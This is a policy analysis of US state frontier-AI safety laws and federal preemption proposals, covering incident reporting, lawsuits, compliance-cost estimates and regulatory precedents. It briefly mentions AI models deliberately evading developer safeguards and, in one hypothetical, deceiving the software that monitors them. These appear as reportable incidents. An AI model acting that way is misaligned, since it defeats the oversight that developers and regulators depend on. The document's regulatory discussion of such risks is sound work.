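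Incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the incidents that count, including model tampering that causes serious harm, a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. A company has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. State officials can pass the reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the public cannot obtain them under California's open-records law. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary that leaves out the companies' names.

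The law protects employees who work on safety and report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk. Large developers must give them a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for false statements about catastrophic risk. California paired these rules with a narrow preemption clause that stops its cities and counties from adding their own rules on the same subject.

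So far, disputes over compliance have mostly concerned what companies wrote in their frameworks. Elon Musk's company xAI published a cursory, general framework that Bullock calls barebones, and he sees no realistic way for California to demand more. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cyberattack capability. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if a model could also work on its own for long periods. A company that writes its own obligations can usually interpret them in a way that puts it in compliance, and it can revise them later.

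### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, eight days after Trump's order against state AI laws. She signed it on condition that the legislature rewrite it, writing that the original bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the rewritten version on March 27, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it has no enforcement record yet.

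The rewrite brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's SB 53. The legislature adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It also dropped a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An earlier amendment had removed outside audits.

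New York still goes further than California. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fees on large developers will fund a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to run the system. The office can write regulations and may consider additional reporting and publication requirements, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains. That power could let New York address a framework like xAI's. The act also covers models developed elsewhere if they operate even partly in New York, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

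The department succeeded the state insurance department, whose 2008 plan for credit default swaps let the state step back if the federal government stepped in. The RAISE Act also allows for federal action. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the new office can accept a federal standard for incident reports in place of the state's own.

The act has no whistleblower section. New York's general labour law already protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, in any industry.

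### Colorado's retreat, and the first lawsuits

Colorado's AI Act was more ambitious, but it addressed discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. It required developers and users of AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and the like. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 while asking legislators to improve it, and the legislature later delayed its start from February to June 2026. In April 2026 xAI sued to block the law, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

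The next month, before the law took effect, Colorado replaced it with SB 189, which drops the duty of care. From January 2027, developers must give documentation to the businesses that use their systems. Those businesses must tell people when an automated system plays a material part in an important decision about them, and must explain unfavourable results. Legislators had wanted changes since 2024, so the lawsuit was probably not the only reason they replaced the law. But it added pressure, even though Congress had not overridden any state AI law.

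xAI had less success in California. In late December 2025 it challenged AB 2013, a state law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that the law took its trade secrets and compelled it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. That was not a final ruling, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act also depend on compulsory disclosure, so the outcome will matter to them as well.

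States have also sued OpenAI. Florida filed suit in June 2026, and eight other state attorneys general followed on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. These suits do not depend on SB 53 or any similar statute, so a ban on state AI law would affect them differently.

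### What binds developers federally

No federal statute requires frontier developers to test their models for catastrophic risk, publish a safety plan or report an incident. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* reported in late September 2026 that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections concerned electricity costs.

The main federal commitments are voluntary. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for all AI) with President Trump. On December 3, the White House announced that six of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a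 month later, so some auditors may start work before the standards exist.

A company that breaks these commitments faces no penalty under the accord. If a company publicly promised an audit and never held one, a state attorney general might argue that it had deceived its customers, but no court has tested that argument.

Federal officials do have some general powers. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what foreigners may obtain, to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock explains that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public entirely. Congress did not write those controls with AI models in mind, and Anthropic had no hearing.

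### Five state actions under four federal texts

The table below shows how four federal texts would apply to state measures like those described above. The texts are the House moratorium of May 2025, the Senate's five-year compromise of June 2025 that was tied to broadband money, the June 2026 draft, and Lori Trahan's November 2026 proposal for a federal floor. The deepfake law in the fourth row is a simple hypothetical law that lets victims sue anyone who shares an AI-made sexual image of them.

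| State action | House text, 2025 | Senate compromise, 2025 | June 2026 draft | Trahan, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Blocked | Blocked if California took the money | Blocked; similar federal duties instead | Survives where stricter |
| RAISE Act | Blocked | Blocked if New York took the money | Mostly blocked; ownership filings might survive | Survives where stricter |
| Colorado's SB 189 | Blocked | Blocked if Colorado took the money | Developers' duties blocked; other businesses' duties may survive | Survives |
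| Deepfake law | Uncertain | Probably survives | Survives | Survives |
| Attorney general's suit over false safety claims | Probably survives | Survives unless it unduly burdens AI | Survives | Survives |

The Senate removed the moratorium from the budget bill before the bill became law on July 4, 2025. If the moratorium had stayed in, California could still have passed SB 53 that September, but it could not have enforced the law until July 2035.

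The fourth row is uncertain under the House text because that text barred states from regulating AI systems, and a law about sharing images does not obviously do that. The law would have been safe if the state had added a criminal penalty. The Senate compromise had an exception for laws protecting a person's likeness, and the June draft leaves states free to regulate what people do with a model after its release.

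New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to tell the state who owns them. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the June draft does not include this requirement. A judge might find that the requirement does not regulate AI development, because it does not tell a company how to build a model.

### What "generally applicable" saves

All but the last of these texts depend on the distinction between laws about AI and generally applicable laws. That distinction is easy to apply to the suits against OpenAI. The attorneys general do not need a statute that mentions chatbots, because they claim that the company lied about the safety of its product, which is illegal for a toy maker too.

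The line is harder to apply when a state uses a general law to make specific rules. California's consumer privacy act covers most large businesses, but the agency that enforces it has written regulations on automated decisions. Bullock thinks the June draft would almost certainly displace some of these regulations, though it would leave the act itself in force. A state could then still apply its existing statutes but could not use them to write rules for AI developers.

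A ban can also leave a right in place while removing the means of using it. Suppose a landlord's software rejects applicants of one race more often. Civil rights law forbids this whether or not the software uses AI, and all four texts would probably leave that law in force. But a rejected applicant may not know that software made the decision. The House moratorium would have blocked laws like Colorado's that require the landlord to disclose this, so the applicant would have had no reason to suspect they had a good claim.

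The June draft adds another difficulty because it would displace state laws "specifically regulating" the development of a model. Bullock points out that no existing preemption statute uses that phrase. It is narrower than "relating to" and probably broader than "expressly regulates", the wording of the federal spam law. Under the spam law's wording, a judge looks only at whether a state law names the forbidden subject. Bullock expects judges applying the June draft to ask what a state law does in practice. The Supreme Court did that in 2012, when California tried to enforce its slaughterhouse rules by banning the sale of meat from slaughterhouses that broke them. The justices treated the sales ban as an order to slaughterhouses and held that federal law displaced it.

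Laws to protect children from chatbots could fail the same way. Idaho's law places duties on companies that operate chatbots, which seems like regulation after release. But if a company can comply only by retraining the model, a judge might call the law a rule about development. The Future of Privacy Forum also expects this problem, and notes that many state laws cover both stages, for example by requiring documents before release for a system that employers will later use.

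The draft's sponsors read their clause more narrowly. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan says the draft would turn SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law into national standards. The only other state laws it names as displaced are AB 2013 (which xAI failed to have suspended) and part of a California law on watermarks in AI-made images. It says state laws on child sexual abuse material would survive.

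Bullock's list is longer, and it includes parts of a Texas statute that forbids developing an AI system with the intent to produce such material. Both can be right, because an ordinary ban on possessing or sharing the material would survive, while the Texas rule, which names AI and applies to the developer, might not. If it did not, Texas prosecutors would lose a way to stop a developer before anyone had made an image. Naming the displaced laws in the bill would settle most of these questions.

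Even when a suit plainly survives a ban, the ban could limit the remedy. If a state proved that OpenAI had misled parents, a judge could order the company to pay penalties and correct its advertising without changing the model. An order to retrain ChatGPT would come closer to regulating development. The state would have a good argument for such an order under the June draft, which protects general laws without limiting the remedies that judges may order under them. Under the Senate compromise, OpenAI could have argued that retraining was an undue burden.

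### Who would know, who could act, and who could sue

For severe risks, a bare ban would mainly remove information that developers must now report. If a developer discovered in March 2027 that its newest model had been deceiving the software that monitors it, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, current law would require the company to tell New York within 72 hours and California within 15 days. Under the 2025 House text, it would not have to tell any American official. If it sold the model in Europe, it might still have to report a serious incident to the European Union's AI Office, so regulators in Brussels could learn of a danger that officials in California and Washington did not know about.

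Under the June 2026 draft, incident reports would go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, and to any state attorney general who asked for them. But the draft's definition of an incident differs from the states'. As the Future of Privacy Forum explains, it leaves out cases in which a model deceives its developers, although a company might still have to mention them in a separate report on risks from internal use. The draft covers near misses better, because it does not require that anyone suffer harm. If a thief copied a model's weights but had not yet used them, the company would have to report the theft under the draft but probably not under SB 53.

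Employees are another source of information, but the draft protects them less than California's law, SB 53, does. Its Section-by-Section Summary says it would protect workers who report a violation of federal AI law. Bullock objects that a company could create a serious danger without breaking any law, and SB 53 protects employees who report that kind of danger. It is unclear whether the draft would displace that protection, since a rule against firing people is not obviously a rule about developing models, but Trahan's office includes whistleblower standards among those it wants to make federal.

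A ban would take away much less power to act in an emergency, because the states have given themselves little. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets an official halt a release. An attorney general could seek a court order under general consumer or nuisance law, but would have to persuade a judge quickly with whatever evidence the state had. The withdrawal of Fable 5 shows that federal officials can move faster. According to Bullock, though, they were apparently caught by surprise and had to improvise, which is a reason to want earlier reports.

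Injured people would keep most of their claims under these texts. SB 53 never gave them a right to sue, so a family harmed by a model would rely on negligence or product liability with or without a ban. The June draft expressly preserves those claims. The 2025 House text did not mention them. It would have displaced any "law or regulation", and in 2002 the Supreme Court read similar words in the federal boat safety statute as not covering injury suits. The White House's March 2026 framework threatened these suits more, because it proposed to override state law on developers' liability.

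Families could lose evidence if a ban removed the publication rules. A published framework records what a company considered dangerous and what it promised to do about it, and a lawyer can compare that with what the company did. Without one, the lawyer would have to find the same facts through a lawsuit after the injury, and would first need enough evidence to bring the suit.

### Thin laws and federal expertise

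Supporters of preemption can argue that the state laws are less useful than this account suggests. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company subject to SB 53's main duties. California's emergency office has no staff of AI researchers comparable to those it would oversee. Illinois requires outside audits but gives no agency explicit power to write rules for them, and each developer chooses and pays its own auditor. Bullock, who opposes the June draft as written, expects that arrangement to reward the auditors who cause their clients the least trouble. A state financial regulator may also struggle, legally and practically, to supervise software companies based in California.

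The federal government has classified intelligence, nuclear and biological laboratories, and long experience writing technical rules. Bullock argues that it should start building expertise on AI now, because it will be responsible for any serious regulation and an agency cannot learn the work in a few months. The June draft would raise the federal centre's yearly funding well above the current $15 million. It would also let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for what companies publish, so that they could no longer comply with a page of generalities.

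That is a strong case for a federal law, but a weaker one for removing state laws before federal officials are ready to use their expertise. The centre's present budget suggests they are far from ready. Bullock also doubts that Commerce would make the work a priority under its secretary, Howard Lutnick, who has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. Meanwhile, the states and the federal government can work together, since California may forward its incident reports to Washington and New York can accept a federal reporting standard once a suitable one exists.

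The state laws are also thin for political reasons. The Associated Press reported in June 2026 that legislators had stepped back from broader bills, which governors had vetoed or derailed as too hard on the industry, and returned with more targeted ones. States can strengthen these laws as risks become clearer, and New York has given a regulator the power to do so without a new statute. Federal drafters copied some of the June draft's provisions almost word for word from SB 53, so even a modest state law has been useful to them.

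Nuclear power is the best precedent for the argument from expertise. Federal law keeps states from regulating radiation safety at power plants, a subject on which few states could match federal engineers. But a specialised federal agency licensed every reactor and could shut one down. States could still decide matters such as whether a new plant made economic sense, and in 1984 the Supreme Court let the family of Karen Silkwood, a worker contaminated with plutonium, seek punitive damages under Oklahoma law. No comparable federal agency regulates frontier AI developers. Until Congress creates one, SB 53 and, from January, the RAISE Act are the main American laws that require developers to report a dangerous model.

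## The case for one national rule

A company that sells the same AI product in every state would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. S&P Global (2025) reported that in late 2025 Trump demanded "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce backed a moratorium on state rules. Some people outside Trump's party also wanted uniformity. In *The Case for a Targeted AI Moratorium*, a paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank close to centrist Democrats, Fung (2025) opposed that year's budget bill but hoped the idea of a moratorium would survive it. Nat Purser, then at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, also wanted a single standard but said only Congress could enact one.

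These supporters do not all want the same thing. One national rule could be a strict federal law, a weak one, or a ban on all regulation, and an argument for one of these may not support the others.

### How many state laws there are

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, complained in March 2026 of "fifty states going in fifty different directions" and cited 1,200 state bills. Hayden (2026) replied in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, an Institute for Family Studies memo, that few of those bills become law and few of the resulting laws bind AI companies.

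The detailed counts support Hayden. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reports in *2025 State of State AI Policy* that legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 144. Of those laws, 67 deal with deepfakes, 22 bind only public bodies, and 27 impose no duties on anyone, for example because they set up a study group. The remaining 28, about 2 percent of the bills introduced, put specific duties on private companies that build or use AI.

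Even fewer laws bind developers. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), an earlier count, found 26 such laws, of which ten apply to companies that build AI systems and 16 apply only to businesses that use them. The ten include an Oregon law that prohibits anything other than a human from using the title of nurse. Only one, California's SB 53, addressed catastrophic risk. New York enacted a second law on that subject, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

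Other trackers define AI laws differently. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted only measures that could affect private companies and found 210 bills, 20 of which had passed. Of 276 laws enacted between 2023 and 2025, Hayden found 33 that placed duties on developers or business users, and these came from only 12 states. New York University's Center on Technology Policy uses a broader definition and counted 159 laws in 2025. Its director, Babwah Brennen, reported in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) that states had enacted 109 more by July 1, 2026, down from 121 by the same date a year earlier. The number of states passing them fell from 39 to 29.

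But Hayden goes too far in treating similar concerns as evidence of a consensus. Fourteen states passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products in the first half of 2026, most modelled on earlier laws in California and New York. Legislators of both parties wanted to protect children from sexual content and encouragement to self-harm, but they disagreed about how. Bills with Republican support were more likely to require strong age checks and parental supervision. A company that runs one chatbot nationwide has to design it to accommodate those differences.

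Developers of the most capable models face much less variety in state law. Only California, New York and Illinois have full frontier laws, though Connecticut has adopted their whistleblower protections. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and says they amount to a national standard in practice. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), from another law firm, describes the Illinois law as part of an emerging patchwork and notes that it adds a requirement for a yearly outside audit.

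The first description fits the laws now on the books better. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that state frontier bills share a core of safety frameworks, risk assessment, risk reduction and publication. Deadlines for reporting incidents differ, but a company that always meets the shortest one will be on time in all three states. The worry about a patchwork is more justified for the next few laws. A Michigan bill would cover developers based on their spending on computing and make incident reporting voluntary.

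### What complying with many laws costs

The Computer & Communications Industry Association's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, gives the fullest version of the cost argument. It argues that differing state laws split the national market into smaller ones and make companies spend time on state-specific features and contracts instead of improving their products. Lawsuits in one state can also make insurers nervous about a product everywhere. If California and Texas made incompatible demands on a tool, a consulting firm might have to stop its staff in the two states from using it together. The International Center for Law & Economics' *State Approaches to AI Regulation Are a Patchwork* similarly argues that overlapping rules prevent software from achieving its usual economies of scale.

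A simple formula shows when this cost is large. Suppose that a company operates in *n* states, that complying with any one state's law on its own would cost *F*, and that a share *s* of the work is common to all the laws. The company does the common work once, so its total cost is

F(1 + (n − 1)(1 − s))

If *F* is $1 million and ten states have 80 percent of the work in common, the first state costs $1 million and each of the other nine adds $200,000. The total is $2.8 million, compared with $10 million if the states had no work in common. The table gives the total for other cases, still with *F* at $1 million.

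| Share of work in common | 3 states | 10 states | 50 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | $1.1 million | $1.45 million | $3.45 million |
| 80 percent | $1.4 million | $2.8 million | $10.8 million |
| 50 percent | $2 million | $5.5 million | $25.5 million |
| None | $3 million | $10 million | $50 million |

Today's frontier laws probably belong near the top left, and the chatbot laws further down and to the right. The formula leaves out some costs, such as tracking bills that never pass and defending against lawsuits, which each state's attorney general can bring however similar the laws are. The formula also fails when two laws contradict each other, because a company cannot satisfy both by doing more work. Wagener raises that possibility but does not name two enacted laws that conflict this way.

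Privacy law offers some evidence. In 2019, before California's consumer privacy act took effect, economists commissioned by the state's attorney general estimated that initial compliance would cost about $55 billion. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favours a single federal privacy law, estimated that fifty state privacy laws could cost out-of-state businesses around $100 billion a year. Both figures are forecasts, and the first is the cost of having a privacy law at all, so an equally strict federal law would not avoid it.

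About twenty states now have general privacy laws, and most of them follow a common template. Several states accept a risk assessment that a company has prepared for another state, if it is comparable in scope. The differences between state requirements have therefore grown more slowly than the number of laws, although California still differs from the rest and companies still complain about the details.

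### The $600 billion estimate

The largest cost figure in the debate comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which claims that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. CFO Dive noted that the association lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google.

The smaller saving is $39 billion from cheaper federal contracts. The government spends about $126 billion a year on professional services such as consulting and accounting, roughly $1.3 trillion over a decade. Wagener takes a survey result that AI makes its users 15 percent more productive and assumes, with no study behind the figure, that preemption would raise adoption among these contractors by 20 percent. Multiplying the two gives a 3 percent gain, and he expects competition to make contractors pass all of it on to the government.

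The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected that AI will raise economic output by 1.5 percent by 2035. Wagener spreads that gain over ten years, for a total of about $3.2 trillion, and multiplies it by the 17.3 percent that the government usually collects.

Wagener wrongly credits the whole gain to preemption. His comparison is correct only if, without preemption, AI would add nothing to the American economy before 2036. He argues that state laws would push most of the benefits beyond the ten-year window, but he does not measure the delay, and even by his account some benefits would arrive within the window. If state laws held back a tenth of the gain, the lost revenue would be about $56 billion. Penn Wharton published its projection in September 2025, two months after the Senate rejected the moratorium,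 so nothing suggests that it describes a country without state AI laws.

Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), Wagener had put the savings at up to $269 billion. Contract savings were larger in that version because he assumed a 25 percent productivity gain, but tax revenue was much smaller, at $204 billion, because he used a different growth forecast. The total later more than doubled because the forecast of AI's value changed, with no new evidence about the cost of state laws.

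Estimates for single laws have a similar weakness. Adam Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, cites a forecast that Colorado's AI Act would cost the state more than 30,000 jobs and $5.5 billion in output. Colorado replaced the act before it took effect, so nobody can test the forecast. The episode does support Thierer's broader worry about costly state laws, since Governor Jared Polis conceded that the act would create a complex compliance regime and said he would prefer a federal framework. But it also shows that a state can correct its own law without an order from Congress.

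### When one state decides for the rest

In testimony to the congressional hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer argued that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation". The complaint has merit on democratic grounds, because a developer that trains one model for the whole country may follow California's rules everywhere, and a Texan who dislikes the result cannot vote against California's legislators. Overlap between state laws does not solve this problem, since a single state's law is enough to cause it. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, also expects frontier companies to adopt the strictest common standard everywhere, as many did with Europe's privacy law.

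Congress has overridden state rules before. In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food, which took effect in July 2016. Food companies feared that it would spread. Connecticut and Maine had passed labelling laws that would take effect once enough other states joined, and about half the states had bills or ballot measures pending. Within a month of Vermont's start date, President Barack Obama signed a law that barred states from requiring their own labels and created a weaker federal requirement.

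Fu and Phillips-Robins draw three conditions from this case. The state's rule was unusual, it had a substantive flaw, and it had a real chance of becoming the national standard. They considered the rule flawed because experts broadly agreed that genetically modified food posed no additional risk, and many thought prominent labels would confuse shoppers.

The federal ban on state labels took effect immediately, but the Agriculture Department did not issue its own labelling rule until December 2018 or require companies to comply until January 2022. For more than five years, no government in the United States could enforce a labelling requirement for these foods. The delay did little harm if the experts were right about the food. A similar delay would matter more for a product whose dangers nobody yet understands.

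California set the first limits on vehicle emissions in the early 1960s because of smog in Los Angeles. Carmakers fought the rules, then argued that California was a special case and other states did not need to copy it. When New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own rules, the industry asked for a national standard. Congress authorised federal limits in 1965 and overrode state ones in 1967, but let California seek permission to keep stricter rules. In 1977 it let other states adopt California's standards, but not write their own.

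The arrangement gave carmakers two standards at most, and California could keep testing stricter limits that federal regulators might later copy. But the political fight continued. In June 2025 Trump signed resolutions cancelling several of California's permissions, and the state sued.

In both cases Congress acted after a conflict had appeared or was close, and it replaced the state rules with a federal one. Fu and Phillips-Robins think the best moment to act is after state laws have begun to multiply but before they become entrenched. They saw no sign of that moment for AI when they wrote in September 2025. That moment is closer now that three large states have frontier laws, at least for the development of the most capable models.

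Even so, the frontier laws meet only some of the Vermont conditions. They shape practice nationwide, but they are no longer unusual, and their basic approach has defenders on the right as well as the left. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Colorado's original act came closer to Vermont's law, except that no other state copied it.

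### Federal expertise and competition with China

The argument based on federal expertise is strongest for dangers such as biological weapons. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite the agencies that Congress built up over decades to regulate drugs and nuclear power. The Food and Drug Administration employs thousands of scientists, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant.

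Federal officials have begun to build something similar for AI on a much smaller scale. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to CSIS. The agreements are voluntary and operate alongside California's law, so federal testing does not require Congress to preempt state laws first.

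Companies that want one expert regulator so they can move faster may be disappointed. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that critics accuse both the drug and the nuclear agencies of slowing innovation well beyond what safety requires. A company facing a slow state regulator can still sell in other states, but a slow national regulator would delay its sales across the country.

Thierer argues that a patchwork of state rules would be "tantamount to shooting ourselves in the foot" at the start of a race with China. If a few months' lead in AI has large military or economic value, the harm from even a small delay could outweigh all the compliance costs in the table above. This argument is serious, and it does not depend on CCIA's estimate being right.

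The argument that state laws delay AI development needs evidence, and there is little so far. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and American developers have released a series of stronger models since then. The Commerce Department's order on Anthropic's Fable 5 took a leading American model off the market in 2026, and no state has done anything comparable.

The state laws most likely to slow the US in its AI race with China concern electricity and buildings. Babwah Brennen counted 28 state laws on data centres in the first half of 2026, some of which give states more control over construction and operation, and dozens of cities have paused new building. Yet Trump's December 2025 order told his advisers not to propose overriding state law on AI computing and data centre infrastructure, and the FRONTIER Act would also leave those laws in place. A supporter of preemption who cared mainly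 about China would probably start with those laws.

### Small firms and large ones

*As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the startup advocacy group Engine, counts more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states this year. Engine objects more to the inconsistency between laws than to any single law, since a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations.

The arithmetic supports Engine's argument. Suppose that a chatbot law costs $100,000 to comply with, that 14 states have one, and that 60 percent of the work is the same in every state. Complying with all 14 laws would cost $620,000, which is 31 percent of revenue for a startup with $2 million in revenue and 0.003 percent for a company with $20 billion. The California privacy study assumed similarly uneven costs of $50,000 for a firm with fewer than 20 workers and $2 million for one with more than 500. At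 those rates, a ten-person firm would pay $5,000 per worker and a 2,000-person firm $1,000.

The argument about a patchwork of state laws has little to do with the frontier laws, whose main duties apply to companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue. It applies to laws on how companies use AI, and the leading federal bills would leave most of those in place. The FRONTIER Act would not preempt state laws on the use of AI or on protecting children, which include most of the chatbot laws. A startup that supported the bill to escape the patchwork could therefore find that almost every law it had complained about still applied.

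States can help small firms more directly by exempting them, as the frontier laws do, or by giving them longer to comply. Exemptions have a drawback when the danger comes from the product and not from the size of the company, because a chatbot that encourages a child to harm himself does the same damage whether a small or a large company made it.

### Four ways to get uniformity

Congress can set a federal ceiling or a federal floor, or it can ban state rules without writing any of its own. States can also accept compliance with another state's law as compliance with their own, as several do with privacy assessments.

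The table uses the earlier example of a company facing ten state laws that share 80 percent of the compliance work. Its figures are based on the assumptions that a federal law would cost the company $1 million, the same as a single state's, and that a stricter state would add $200,000.

| Arrangement | What the company must do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate state laws | Meet all ten | $2.8 million |
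| Federal floor, two states stricter | Meet the federal law and two sets of additions | $1.4 million |
| Federal floor, all ten states stricter | Meet the federal law and ten sets of additions | $3 million |
| Federal ceiling | Meet the federal law | $1 million |
| States accept each other's rules | Meet one state's law and file proof in the others | $1 million, plus filing |
| Ban with no rules | Nothing | Nothing |

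A floor helps only if most states add nothing to it. If every state adds something, the company pays slightly more than it did before, which is why many companies resist the idea. A ceiling saves $1.8 million by ending the repeated work. A ban saves another $1 million, but that saving comes from removing the duties, not from making them uniform. Supporters of a ban therefore have to argue separately that the duties are worth less than they cost. CCIA's estimate leaves out this step, because it covers only the removal of state laws and doesn't account for the cost of a federal replacement.

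The argument from expertise supports a federal standard enforced by an agency, whether that standard sets a floor or a ceiling for state rules. It can't support a ban, because a ban gives federal experts nothing to enforce.

Thierer's complaint about Sacramento and Albany supports a federal ceiling. It can also support a ban on state rules if Congress has judged that the subject needs none, as it did with air fares in 1978. A Texan could accept that as a national decision. But if Congress has merely put off the question, the ban blocks California's rules without giving the Texan a national decision.

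Competition with China could justify any of the four, depending on what slows American developers down. If duplicated work slows them, a ceiling would remove the duplication. If the duties themselves slow them, only weaker rules or none would help, and anyone making that argument has to address the risk that a stolen model or a serious accident would harm the United States more than the rules did. The burden on small firms supports a ceiling on the laws that apply to them, but exemptions would relieve much of that burden.

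State officials mostly reject the two arrangements that would take away their power. In late 2025, the leaders of the National Conference of State Legislatures, from Illinois and Montana, said they strongly opposed any effort to override state AI laws and called for "partnership, not preemption". In 2026, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI law, arguing that it would fragment regulation, but he signed it.

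Support for a federal floor is growing in the House. On November 19, Lori Trahan released a summary that turns the FRONTIER Act's limits on states into a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats will hold the House majority in the next Congress, which makes a pure ceiling harder to pass.

### What developers would gain

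AI companies want a national standard but disagree about its contents. OpenAI supports basing it on the framework that California, New York and Illinois share, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Anthropic has drafted its own federal bill. xAI has challenged state laws in Colorado and California in court. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025), Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which backs many AI startups, propose that Congress govern the national market for AI and that states police harmful uses within their borders.

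CCIA wants what it calls a consistent national approach. In its review of the year's state laws, CCIA (2026) accepted that legislators were responding to legitimate concerns but objected to broad definitions and expansive liability. It was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act in July. Its absence is understandable, because its members train large models but also sell AI in search, shopping and advertising, and the act would leave most state law on those products in force.

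Ending duplicated paperwork is worth very little to the largest developers. With three frontier laws and 90 percent of the work in common, the formula gives a total of $1.2 million, against $1 million for a single law. The $200,000 difference is negligible for a company with billions in revenue. Protection from laws that states have not yet written is worth far more. New York's new office can write regulations, Illinois will require audits from 2028, and a state could eventually revive the ban on unsafe releases that New York dropped. A federal ceiling could rule out all of these, but so could a ban on state regulation that requires nothing of the companies in return.

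Some developers would also benefit from shields against lawsuits, which the White House proposed in March 2026. Uniformity is a weak argument for these shields. Negligence law varies somewhat from state to state, but carmakers and drug companies have long sold products nationwide under it. A developer that wanted one liability rule could ask Congress for a uniform duty of care instead of immunity.

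Developers also have reason to prefer the existing state model to whatever might come later. CSIS found that the most burdensome state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do had become law. A federal ceiling copied from those laws would cost the leading companies almost nothing at first, and states could not then impose stricter rules.

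## What a ban does to learning and to later legislation

The arguments for one national rule mostly concern what differing laws cost companies now. A ban also affects what officials will know about AI in a few years and whether Congress will have any reason to pass AI legislation.

### Waiting is different from a ban

Governments have the most room to shape a technology when they know least about it. The British researcher David Collingridge described this problem, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in 1980. While a technology is new, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time people can see those consequences, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, observe that writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his argument.

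Supporters of a moratorium rely on the first half of the dilemma. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* argues that AI is a collection of different computational methods, so early rules are either too broad, stifling useful systems, or too narrow, missing new ones. The American Enterprise Institute's *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (2025) gives the example of Colorado's AI Act, which had to specify that calculators and spellcheckers were not AI unless they became a substantial factor in an important decision.

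Opponents of preemptive bans argue that by the time a ban ends, schools, hospitals and employers may have built their work around AI systems that are hard to remove.

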